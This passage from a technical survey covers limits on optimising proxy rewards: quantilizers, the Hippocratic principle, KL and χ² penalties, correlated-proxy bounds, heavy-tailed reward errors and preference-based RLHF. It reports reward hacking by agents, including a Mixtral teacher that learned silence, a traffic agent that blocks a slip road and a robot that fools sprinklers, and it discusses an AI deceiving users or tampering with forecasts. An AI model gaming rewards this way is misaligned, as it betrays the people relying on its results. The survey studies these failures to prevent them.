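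The harm in this example comes from the pattern of trades, not from any single trade. If the total harm is instead a sum of separate harms, one for each step, and the agent's choices do not affect later rounds, a ratio of 2 per step at most doubles the total, however many steps there are. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends this idea to problems where actions do affect later states, and treats the hidden harm as an unknown penalty on the reward at each step. For penalties of this kind, it is enough that the agent's occupancy measure is nowhere more than 1/q times the baseline's, which is a far looser limit than a cap on whole trajectories. There is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the time, and an algorithm can find one in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. A designer who uses this version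 has to be confident that no serious harm depends on a pattern the state leaves out.

### The Hippocratic principle

A quantilizer compares costs with the baseline's, but a user mainly wants to know whether to switch the system on. In 2021 Kosoy proposed a requirement for that decision, the *Hippocratic principle*: an AI should not make things worse, in expectation and by the user's own lights, than if the user had handled them alone. In the formal version, υ is a possible world, drawn from the AI's prior beliefs, and V_υ is the value of the outcome in that world from the user's point of view. The principle requires

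E_υ [ max(0, V_υ(user acts) − V_υ(AI acts)) ] ≤ ζ

for a small admissible loss ζ. It must hold for every rule about when to measure the outcome, so the AI cannot pass by postponing the harm.

The formula takes the maximum with zero, so good outcomes in one world do not offset harm in another. Suppose the AI improves on the user by 0.2 in a world with 90% probability and does worse by 0.5 in a world with 10% probability. On average it gains 0.13, but the left side of the formula is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the AI fails the requirement if ζ is 0.01. The requirement is still milder than Petrik and colleagues' worst-case requirement, since each world counts in proportion to its probability. Within a single world, V_υ averages over chance, so many small benefits can outweigh a rare disaster.

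Kosoy argues that the principle settles whether a user who has a Hippocratic AI should run it or keep looking for a better design. Looking for a better design is one of the things the user might do without the AI, so running the AI is at least as good, up to ζ.

An AI that always lets the user act meets the requirement trivially, so Kosoy outlined a protocol that could also improve on the user. The user and the AI share one channel, such as a keyboard, and the AI decides at each moment which of them controls it. While working on a task, the user regularly reports a forecast of the probability that they will have succeeded or failed by each future date if they continue alone. By watching, the AI learns what the user tends to do and how those actions change the forecasts.

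The AI could now simply steer towards high forecasts, but it might do so by deceiving the user or tampering with the reports. Kosoy counts any such corruption as a failure of the task. A user with accurate forecasts has then already put a limit on it, because the chance of corruption when the user acts alone cannot exceed the forecast chance of failure. Call that chance ε. If the AI quantilizes over the user's behaviour and keeps the top fraction φ, the likelihood-ratio bound gives

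Pr[corrupted forecast] ≤ ε/φ

Suppose the user sees a 30% chance of eventual success and a 0.1% chance of failing within the next day. The AI takes over for that day with φ = 0.05, so the chance of corruption is at most 2%. If the honest forecasts at the end of such days average 36%, the true chance of success is at least 0.98 × 36%, or about 35%, which is above the user's initial 30%. With φ = 0.001, the limit on the chance of corruption would be 100%, so the forecasts would provide no evidence.

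The manoeuvres have to be short because people want help with tasks they would probably fail at. This user forecasts a 70% chance of eventual failure, and dividing 0.7 by any φ below 0.7 gives a limit above 100%. The chance of failing by tomorrow, however, is usually small even when eventual failure is likely. After each manoeuvre the user makes a new forecast, and the AI can carry out another if the forecast risk of imminent failure is still low.

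The likelihood ratio compounds over many manoeuvres, which is how the AI in this protocol gets far beyond what the user could do. Safety therefore depends on the forecasts rather than on the overall ratio. Risk also accumulates, so each manoeuvre has to improve the outlook by more than the risk it adds. Fifty manoeuvres that each carry a 2% risk of corruption could leave only a 36% chance of avoiding it. The protocol also needs the user to forecast accurately and the AI to have learned the user's behaviour well. Kosoy offered the protocol as evidence that the principle is achievable, but later said that the outline was not entirely right and pointed to a revised version.

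### Can such an agent compete?

One reader of the proposal doubted that an agent could achieve superhuman results by steering through states that people recognise as good. Chess programs win partly with moves that most people would judge bad. The programs are so much stronger than human players that people may misjudge a large share of the best moves, including some they approve of for the wrong reasons. The reader also suggested that a powerful AI could reach a goal of its own through a series of human-looking actions.

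Kosoy replied that the AI in the protocol has no such long-term goal, because each manoeuvre aims only at the user's evaluation at the end of that manoeuvre. In chess, the AI would repeatedly reach positions that the user considers good but could have reached only by luck. It would play much better than the user, though not as well as a program that tried to win. Kosoy conceded that the AI might therefore not be competitive with an unconstrained, unaligned one, but thought that its performance might be good enough. The reply addresses the worry about hidden goals only if the AI optimises nothing but the forecasts. Whether its performance is good enough also depends on the task, since a modest improvement on human chess is of little use against an opponent who has the unconstrained program.

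### When the baseline is itself a prediction

So far the agent has had access to the demonstrator's true probabilities. In practice it usually has a model that predicts the demonstrator. A language model trained on human text is such a model, and developers commonly use it as the reference policy for later training by reinforcement. They also tend to use a penalty on KL divergence instead of a strict cap. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises the reward R minus β times the KL divergence:

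π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(R(y|x)/β)

The formula multiplies each reply's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, the probability of a reply with a reward of 1 rises by a factor of e⁵, about 148, relative to that of a reply with a reward of 0.5. If the reference policy gave the first reply a probability of 0.1% and all other replies have a reward of 0.5, the trained policy gives it about 13%. A reply with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under the trained policy, whatever its reward.

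KL divergence therefore offers some protection against things the reference policy would never do. But *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this protection may be lost when the reference policy is a model of the demonstrator. Suppose a doctor never gives a dangerous dose, but a model of the doctor gives it 1% of the time because it has too little evidence to rule it out. The KL divergence from the doctor to the model is only 0.01, so the model counts as an excellent imitation. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the doctor. A strict cap fails in the same way, since with q = 0.1 the agent may give the dose 10% of the time.

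The problem is worst in new situations, where a careful predictor has to keep an open mind. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs hypotheses about the demonstrator as AIXI weighs hypotheses about its environment. The proof uses the same kind of altered program as the safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs, but here the alteration helps the agent get around the limit. For every hypothesis about the demonstrator, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event E and afterwards predicts a policy that nearly maximises the agent's reward. The altered program is longer by Δ bits, the sum of

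- the length of a program that computes the reward;
- the length of a program that recognises E;
- the length of a program for one number that the search for the policy needs;
- a small constant.

As with Golden Handcuffs, the altered hypotheses keep at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's posterior until E happens. After E, the agent can follow the reward-maximising policy for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, however cautious the demonstrator is. If Δ is 30, this limit is about 21 *nats* (the unit for KL with natural logarithms).

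More demonstrations help very little. They help only by including more of the simple events, so that the next unprecedented event takes a longer program to recognise. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions however much data their developers collect.

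Changing the measure of distance does not solve the problem. *Total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, is worse. A limit of 0.01 lets an agent move 1% of its probability to whichever action has the highest reward, even if the baseline is a perfect copy of the demonstrator and never takes that action. The choice between KL and χ² matters when the proxy reward is flawed, but neither can correct an imitator that gives too much probability to the wrong actions.

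### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and they trained an agent to play the teacher. They rewarded the agent for how positive the student's replies sounded, as scored by a separate sentiment model. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, measured against the original Mixtral.

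With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a reward of 0.5 because an empty reply counts as neutral. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The teacher also switched to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy with moderate success.

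An agent with a budget of 10 nats can always do something that the reference policy does only once in e¹⁰ conversations, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's prediction of it, as the theory suggests.

The trained teachers were also worse than the baseline. In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original Mixtral better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often and the 20-nat teacher more often, even though the divergence per token fell. Developers who look only at divergence per token could therefore miss a large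 change in behaviour.

The experiment confirms part of the theory. The agent found a simple behaviour that the predictor had not ruled out and switched to it with little measured departure from the predictor. But silence is simple in itself, whereas the theorem concerns policies that are simple because they maximise reward. Silence is also poor teaching rather than a catastrophic outcome. The results cover only six trained teachers, after the researchers discarded one that had not learned to earn much reward.

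### Asking where the predictions disagree

Cohen and colleagues' proposed replacement builds on an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2022. The imitator keeps every sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability.

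| | Small dose | Medium dose | Large dose | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the true model is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the demonstrator, and a cap on the likelihood ratio carries over in the same way. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

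To keep the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, the plausibility threshold must be below δ times that model's prior weight. If that weight is one in a million and δ = 0.01, the imitator must keep models with as little as a hundred-millionth of the posterior weight. The more models it keeps, the more often they disagree and the more often it has to ask the demonstrator. For the original imitator, the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rare. But the bound still allows the probability of asking to be about 1% after a million steps.

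Nobody has tested the proposal, because the imitator cannot be computed exactly and nobody knows a good approximation. A group of neural networks might represent the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the group may leave out a plausible one. They also accept that an agent this close to human behaviour may never reach the highest levels of performance, and expect it to be "decently-superhuman" at best.

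On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another replied that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably also extrapolate from past normal behaviour. In another comment, a reader argued that rewards extrapolate further, because curing malaria deserves a high reward even if it takes steps that no person would take. The likelihood-ratio bound partly supports the objection, because it applies to any non-negative quantity, including a benefit. If the demonstrators would find a cure with a probability of one in a million, an agent with a cap of 1,000 would find it with a probability of at most one in 1,000.

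## Optimising a proxy reward without falling below the baseline

A quantilizer is guaranteed to be no worse than its baseline only if the designer knows an upper limit on the harm that the proxy leaves out. Laidlaw and colleagues instead require knowing how well the proxy tracks the true reward on what the baseline already does. They call a reward a *correlated proxy* if its correlation r with the true reward, weighted by the baseline's occupancy measure, is above zero. They define *reward hacking* as optimising such a proxy and ending with a lower true return than the baseline's.

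In one of their simulations, an agent controls a few cars among many human drivers, and the true reward depends on how long people take to get to work. Average speed is a sensible proxy because faster traffic means shorter journeys when people drive normally. An agent trained only on speed parks a car on the slip road. This keeps motorway traffic flowing freely but leaves the cars behind the parked one waiting forever, a situation human drivers almost never cause.

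The condition r > 0 rules out proxies that were never plausible, such as the negative of the true reward. An agent trained on it would also do badly, but not because it had hacked a good proxy. The condition is still loose enough for real cases, because a correlated proxy can be wrong by any amount in situations that the baseline never visits. Earlier researchers had required the proxy to be a rescaled copy of the true reward, or to stay within a fixed distance of it everywhere.

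### A lower bound on the true gain

Both gains in the theorem are improvements over the baseline in average reward per step. The unit for each is the standard deviation of that reward over the baseline's behaviour. If the agent never visits a state-action pair that the baseline never visits, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Here χ² is the divergence between the agent's and the baseline's occupancy measures. The square-root term penalises departure from the baseline. It is zero when the agent copies the baseline exactly or the proxy is perfect, and it grows as the agent moves further from the baseline or the correlation weakens.

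To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the baseline's behaviour, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the baseline's occupancy measure to the agent's can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The proxy gain therefore exceeds r times the true gain by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ², and rearranging gives the theorem.

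Suppose r = 0.8 and the agent has raised the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² = 4, the penalty is √(0.36 × 4) = 1.2, and the guaranteed true gain is (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.375. If χ² = 9, the penalty is 1.8 and the bound is −0.375, so the agent may be worse than the baseline. The bound reaches zero at χ² = 6.25. In the earlier insulin example, a policy that gave large doses 100 times as often as the baseline had a χ² of 9.81, so this proxy gain would not guarantee that the policy does as well as the baseline.

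A weaker correlation reduces how large the bound can be, despite the factor 1/r, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ². With χ² = 4, the bound cannot exceed 1 if r = 0.8, or 0.42 if r = 0.4.

An agent that maximises the right-hand side cannot end below the baseline because copying the baseline scores zero, as in Petrik and colleagues' method. Laidlaw and colleagues call their approximate version *ORPO* (occupancy-regularized policy optimization). It trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the baseline's. The algorithm uses the discriminator's output to estimate the likelihood ratio and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever that ratio is high.

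### The worst reward that fits the correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, set up a game like Syed and Schapire's, in which the opponent may choose any true reward with correlation r to the proxy. They solve the opponent's side exactly, which gives

true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

The departure from the baseline can be pictured as an arrow of length √χ². If χ² = 4, the arrow has length 2, with a component of 1.5 in the proxy's direction and √(4 − 1.5²) = 1.32 in a direction the proxy does not measure. A true reward with correlation 0.8 puts a weight of 0.8 on the proxy's direction and 0.6 on directions the proxy does not measure. The opponent chooses the true reward so that all of the 0.6 counts against the agent, which leaves a gain of 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1.32 = 0.41.

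| χ² (r = 0.8, proxy gain 1.5) | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Liu and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.41 |
| 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.375 | −0.36 |

A proxy gain of 1.5 requires a χ² of at least 2.25. At 2.25 the whole arrow points along the proxy, leaving no part in any other direction for the opponent to exploit. Both bounds are zero at the same χ², so they guarantee that the agent matches the baseline in exactly the same cases. At every other χ², the newer bound is tighter. Since it is the exact worst case, improving on it takes more knowledge about the true reward.

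Liu and colleagues supply such knowledge in a variant called Linear Max-Min, which assumes, as Syed and Schapire did, that the true reward is a sum of known features with non-negative weights. The opponent then controls only the weights, whereas in their general method, Max-Min, it can choose any reward with the right correlation. The linear variant also lets a designer see which features the policy is most likely to neglect.

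### When the bound blocks a real improvement

These methods may rule out a real improvement. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, with r set to 0.5, the agent chooses between actions A and B two thirds of the time. Action A earns 1 on both the true reward and the proxy, while B earns −1 on the true reward and 0 on the proxy. The remaining third of the time, the true reward is 0 and the proxy is −1, whatever the agent does. The baseline chooses between A and B by coin toss.

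Always choosing A is better than tossing the coin, with a true gain of 0.82 standard deviations and a proxy gain of 0.41. But χ² is 0.67, the penalty is 0.71, and the bound is −0.6. A smaller shift towards A shrinks the gain and the penalty in the same proportion, so the bound is negative for every shift, and an agent that maximises it will keep tossing the coin. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem like this, where a better policy exists but no policy has a positive bound. For every such r, they also construct a problem where maximising the bound leads to the best policy, so the correlation alone does not determine whether the agent can improve.

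### Why a limit on actions is not enough

Language-model developers usually penalise differences between the learned and baseline policies' actions, not their occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no such penalty based on the usual divergences gives a comparable guarantee over long horizons, however it is scaled.

The proof uses two states, here called A and B. State A gives a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of −1, and B gives the reverse. The agent can move from A to B but not back. The two rewards agree in every other state, so their overall correlation can still be 0.8. With γ = 0.99, the baseline leaves A with probability 1% per step and spends 5% of its discounted time in each of the two states. A policy that leaves A with probability 2% per step spends 3.3% of its discounted time in A and 6.7% in B. Its true return is 0.033 lower than the baseline's, and its proxy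 return is higher by the same amount.

The KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions, averaged over all steps, is 0.00013. A penalty on it would need a weight above about 250 to deter the agent from this policy. With γ = 0.999 and leaving probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, preventing the same harm would take a weight of about 2,600. The χ² divergence between the occupancy measures is about 0.011 in both cases. That gives a penalty of 0.063, nearly twice the proxy gain, so the agent stays with the baseline.

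For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two kinds of limit are the same. Even if each token counts as an action, the KL divergences are equal, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. This no longer holds when users or software tools respond between the model's messages, since what the model wrote doesn't determine those responses.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on the traffic and diabetes simulators and three other tasks. In a simulated pandemic, the agent sets the level of lockdown and the proxy omits political costs. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every tomato look watered. In the chatbot task, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward. The table gives the median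 true return over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher returns are better. The occupancy measures are over state-action pairs.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
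| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | as for actions | 6.86 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | as for actions | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent ended far below the baseline in every environment. Penalties on actions did not beat the baseline in the glucose task and made no real difference in the pandemic, where the small gain with KL was within the variation between runs. Penalties on occupancy beat the baseline in all four tasks where they differ from penalties on actions. The advantage of χ² over KL is less consistent. In the pandemic, when the occupancy measures counted only states, KL did better, with −10.24 against −10.68 for χ².

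In the chatbot task, χ² mainly made training more reliable. In all five χ² runs, GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's replies to the baseline's 52% to 54% of the time. With KL, the median was 51.5%, but one run fell to 12%. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the "true" reward because they found that enough optimisation could hack the larger reward model too.

These are best cases, since the researchers picked each penalty weight by looking at the true return, which a designer could not do. Other weights gave much worse results. In the glucose task, the χ² occupancy penalty gave −164 thousand at the smallest weight they tried and −113 thousand at the largest, both well below the baseline. The theorem predicts the shortfall at the smallest weight but not at the largest, where the objective can never favour a departure from the baseline. An agent that maximised that objective exactly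 would have done at least as well as the baseline, so the shortfall there must come from the approximations in training.

### How much the guarantees certify in practice

Liu and colleagues reran the comparison in the same five environments and reported worst cases as well as measured returns. The baseline scores zero, and the unit is again one standard deviation of the true reward on the baseline's behaviour.

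| Method | Traffic, any correlated reward | Traffic, linear rewards | Pandemic, any correlated reward | Pandemic, linear rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −19,600 | −0.69 | −5.3 million | −2.41 |
| ORPO, discriminator trained longer | −13,500 | −0.44 | −4.5 million | −1.36 |
| Max-Min | −268 | −0.06 | −63 | −1.11 |
| Linear Max-Min | −11,900 | 0.20 | −682,000 | 0.65 |

Max-Min greatly improved the general worst case, but every figure for it is still negative, as were those in the other three environments. Since the two bounds change sign together, neither theorem certified any of these policies. Max-Min's −268 in traffic implies a χ² of about 80,000, while its proxy gain of 3.6 could justify one of only about 14. The worst cases also leave out state-action pairs that the baseline never visited, where the true reward could be anything. ORPO spent a little time in such pairs in the traffic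 task, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a discriminator trained too briefly to recognise them.

Only Linear Max-Min had positive worst cases, and only if the true reward is a sum of the features it was given. When the opponent could also use features that appear in the true reward but not in the proxy, its worst cases fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic.

Measured true returns were much better than these worst cases, because the simulators' true rewards are not chosen to hurt the agent. In traffic, all four methods beat the baseline by more than 10 standard deviations. In the pandemic, ORPO's return of −12.84 was below the baseline's −12.01, while Linear Max-Min reached −9.90. In the chatbot task, ORPO gained 8.3 standard deviations and Max-Min 5.4, so improving the worst case reduced ordinary performance somewhat.

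### Heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty

A KL penalty has another weakness when the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

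The construction raises the total probability of all replies that score above some level t to c/t, where c is a fixed number. For example, if the proxy exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and c = 10, the construction raises that probability to 10/t.

| Level t | Baseline's probability of exceeding t | New probability | Proxy gain | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
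| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The proxy gain stays at 15 while the KL divergence vanishes. The agent in the last row behaves almost always like the baseline, but once in 100,000 replies it writes something that gets an extremely high proxy score. If those scores are errors, nobody benefits from them. Kwa and colleagues show that when the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches a level no higher than the baseline's as the KL divergence goes to zero. In that limit the agent is hardly worse than the baseline, but none of its proxy gain reflects a real improvement. If rare replies can do unlimited harm, the agent can be much worse than the baseline even when the KL divergence is tiny.

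The result also covers KL divergence between occupancy measures, so comparing states as well as actions does not help. Limiting the χ² divergence does help, provided that the proxy's variance is finite. In the table's example, the standard deviation is 0.87, so a gain of 15 requires a χ² divergence of at least 300. With even heavier tails, the variance is infinite, the correlation r is undefined, and the two bounds on the true gain no longer apply.

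Light tails are not sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Independence is a strong condition, and errors can violate it even if they average zero at every level of quality. For example, a reward model might judge very good and very bad replies perfectly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. If those errors vary more than quality does, the very highest scores go almost entirely to overrated mediocre replies.

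Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two small open reward models to test for heavy tails, and most of the evidence suggested light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. A light-tailed score also suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. A designer can remove the problem by capping the reward, but only if extreme outcomes do not matter. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss.

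In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with the *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures indexed by an order α. It approaches KL as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and at infinite α is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, which a quantilizer caps. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite when the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), where K sets the scale. This holds even for θ below 1, where a KL limit can fail. Their theorem does not cover the power-law tail in the table, which falls more slowly.

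They also study *best-of-n*, the approximation to a quantilizer that keeps the best of n draws. The expected score grows at most roughly as (log n)^(1/θ), so with θ = 0.5, going from 10 draws to 1,000 can multiply it by about nine. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences designed to fool the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to a more trusted reward than KL penalties did. These guarantees limit how high a score can grow, but they do not ensure that the true reward rises with it.

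Most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Kwa and colleagues argue that the penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Where the correlation comes from

Both bounds on the true gain depend on r, which involves the true reward, and nobody has written that reward down. Overestimating r is the more serious error. With the proxy gain of 1.5 and χ² = 9, a designer who believes that r = 0.9 would calculate a true gain of at least 0.22 from Liu and colleagues' formula. If r is really 0.6, the agent could be 1.18 standard deviations worse than the baseline. An underestimate is safe, because a policy with a positive bound at a low correlation also has one at any higher correlation.

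If people can score a sample of the baseline's behaviour by the true reward, the designer can estimate r. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end of a confidence interval for r. With 100 scored examples and a sample correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 0.86. Using 0.72 instead of 0.8 lowers the guaranteed gain for χ² = 4 from 0.41 to 0.15.

Such an interval can fail badly when the hidden harm is rare. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward except in one case in 1,000, where there is a hidden loss of 100 standard deviations of the proxy. That loss accounts for most of the variance of the true reward, so the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is only 0.30. A random sample of 100 cases will include no such case 90% of the time, and the estimated correlation will then be 1.

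Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward's mean squared error on the baseline's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. For example, an error of 20% of the variance gives r ≥ 0.8. But that error has to be measured against the true reward, and human ratings can substitute for the true reward only if they are accurate.

Liu and colleagues had no estimate of r in their experiments. They trained with several values and kept the one with the best worst case. That rule leans towards trusting the proxy, because for any policy with a positive proxy gain, a higher r leaves fewer rewards for the opponent to choose from and so improves the worst case automatically. In the glucose task it selected 0.9. They also reported Max-Min's true return for all nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in four environments:

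| Environment | Baseline | Values of r that beat the baseline | Best return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | 0.3 and 0.4 | −733 | −1,428 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | 0.7 to 0.9 | −11.0 | −19.3 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | −33.3 | −169.3 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 8.24 | 0.13 |

Max-Min beat the baseline in 13 of the 36 settings. With r = 0.1, it ended below the baseline in all four environments, even though a low r is meant to keep the agent close to the baseline. As with ORPO's largest penalty, the theory cannot explain this result. The likely cause is that neural networks estimate χ² and optimise the policy only approximately. A designer therefore cannot rely on a low r to match the baseline's return.

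Liu and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a way to avoid choosing r. For each possible r, they would find the best worst-case result that any policy could achieve. They would then pick the single policy that falls least short of those results across all values of r.

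## Learning the reward from human preferences

Max-Min and ORPO take the proxy reward as given and require the designer to know how closely it follows the true reward. Developers who learn the reward from people's judgments can also use those judgments to estimate how uncertain it is. Most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one, so developers usually collect *pairwise comparisons*. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, someone asked a chatbot who the president of South Africa was and preferred an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma.

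People do not always choose the better answer. The usual way to allow for this is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

Pr[a preferred to b | x] = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, a and b are two answers, and r is the true reward. Answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%.

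*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) typically has three stages. First, supervised fine-tuning produces the reference policy. Developers then fit a reward r̂ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. Finally, they train the model to earn a high r̂, with the usual KL penalty.

### What comparisons can identify

As with HC-RLHF's cost model, comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward, because adding a constant to the reward of every answer leaves r(x,a) − r(x,b) unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons cannot show whether the best answer to a prompt is excellent or just the least bad.

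Comparisons between answers to the same prompt x determine their rewards only up to a constant c(x), so they cannot identify either policy's return, but they can identify baseline regret. If both policies receive the same prompts, adding c(x) to the reward of every answer to x changes J(π) and J(π_ref) by the same amount, the average of c(x), and leaves J(π) − J(π_ref) unchanged. The constants also cancel in regret against the optimum, but estimating that regret requires evidence about the best answer, which may never have appeared in a comparison.

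The same reasoning applies when people compare whole trajectories. Ren and Xie (2026) point out in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that people cannot detect a constant added to every trajectory's return from these comparisons, but that it does not change which policy is best. A constant attached to a state in the middle of the task would matter, because two policies may reach that state at different rates.

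### When the evidence justifies a change

The max-min argument now carries over to rewards. Let ℛ̂ be a confidence set containing every reward that explains the comparisons almost as well as r̂ does. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from this rule, which they take from earlier work by Zhan and colleagues:

π̂ = arg max over π, min over r in ℛ̂, of J(π, r) − J(π_ref, r)

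As in Petrik and colleagues' proof, the chosen policy is no worse than the reference if the true reward is in ℛ̂, however poor the coverage. When data on an answer are sparse, its possible rewards span a wide range, so the policy will not favour that answer and at worst misses an improvement.

Suppose the reference policy answers a question with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Let Δ be B's reward minus A's. A policy that answers B with probability p has an expected reward (p − 0.1) · Δ higher than the reference policy's.

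| Comparisons won by B | Approximate 95% interval for B's win rate | Interval for Δ | Chosen p | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 61% to 79% | 0.45 to 1.32 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 7 of 10 | 42% to 98% | −0.34 to 4.12 | 0.1 | 0 |

With 100 comparisons, B is better under every reward in the set, so the policy always gives B. With ten, raising p would lose reward if Δ is negative, and lowering it would lose reward if Δ is positive, so the policy leaves p unchanged. The normal approximation behind these intervals is crude for ten comparisons, but more accurate intervals also include a win rate of 50%.

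Coverage determines how quickly such evidence builds up. If both answers in each pair come from the reference policy, 18% of pairs contain one A and one B, so getting 100 useful comparisons takes about 560 pairs. If the reference policy gave B only 0.1% of the time, it would take about 50,000 pairs.

### What RLHF with a KL penalty lacks

Standard RLHF uses only the fitted reward, and the fitted Δ is 0.85 in both rows of the table. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.5, the trained policy therefore gives B 38% of the time in both. If Δ is really −0.34, this policy is about 0.09 worse than the reference. A heavier penalty would reduce that loss, but it would also keep the policy closer to the reference when 100 comparisons support the change.

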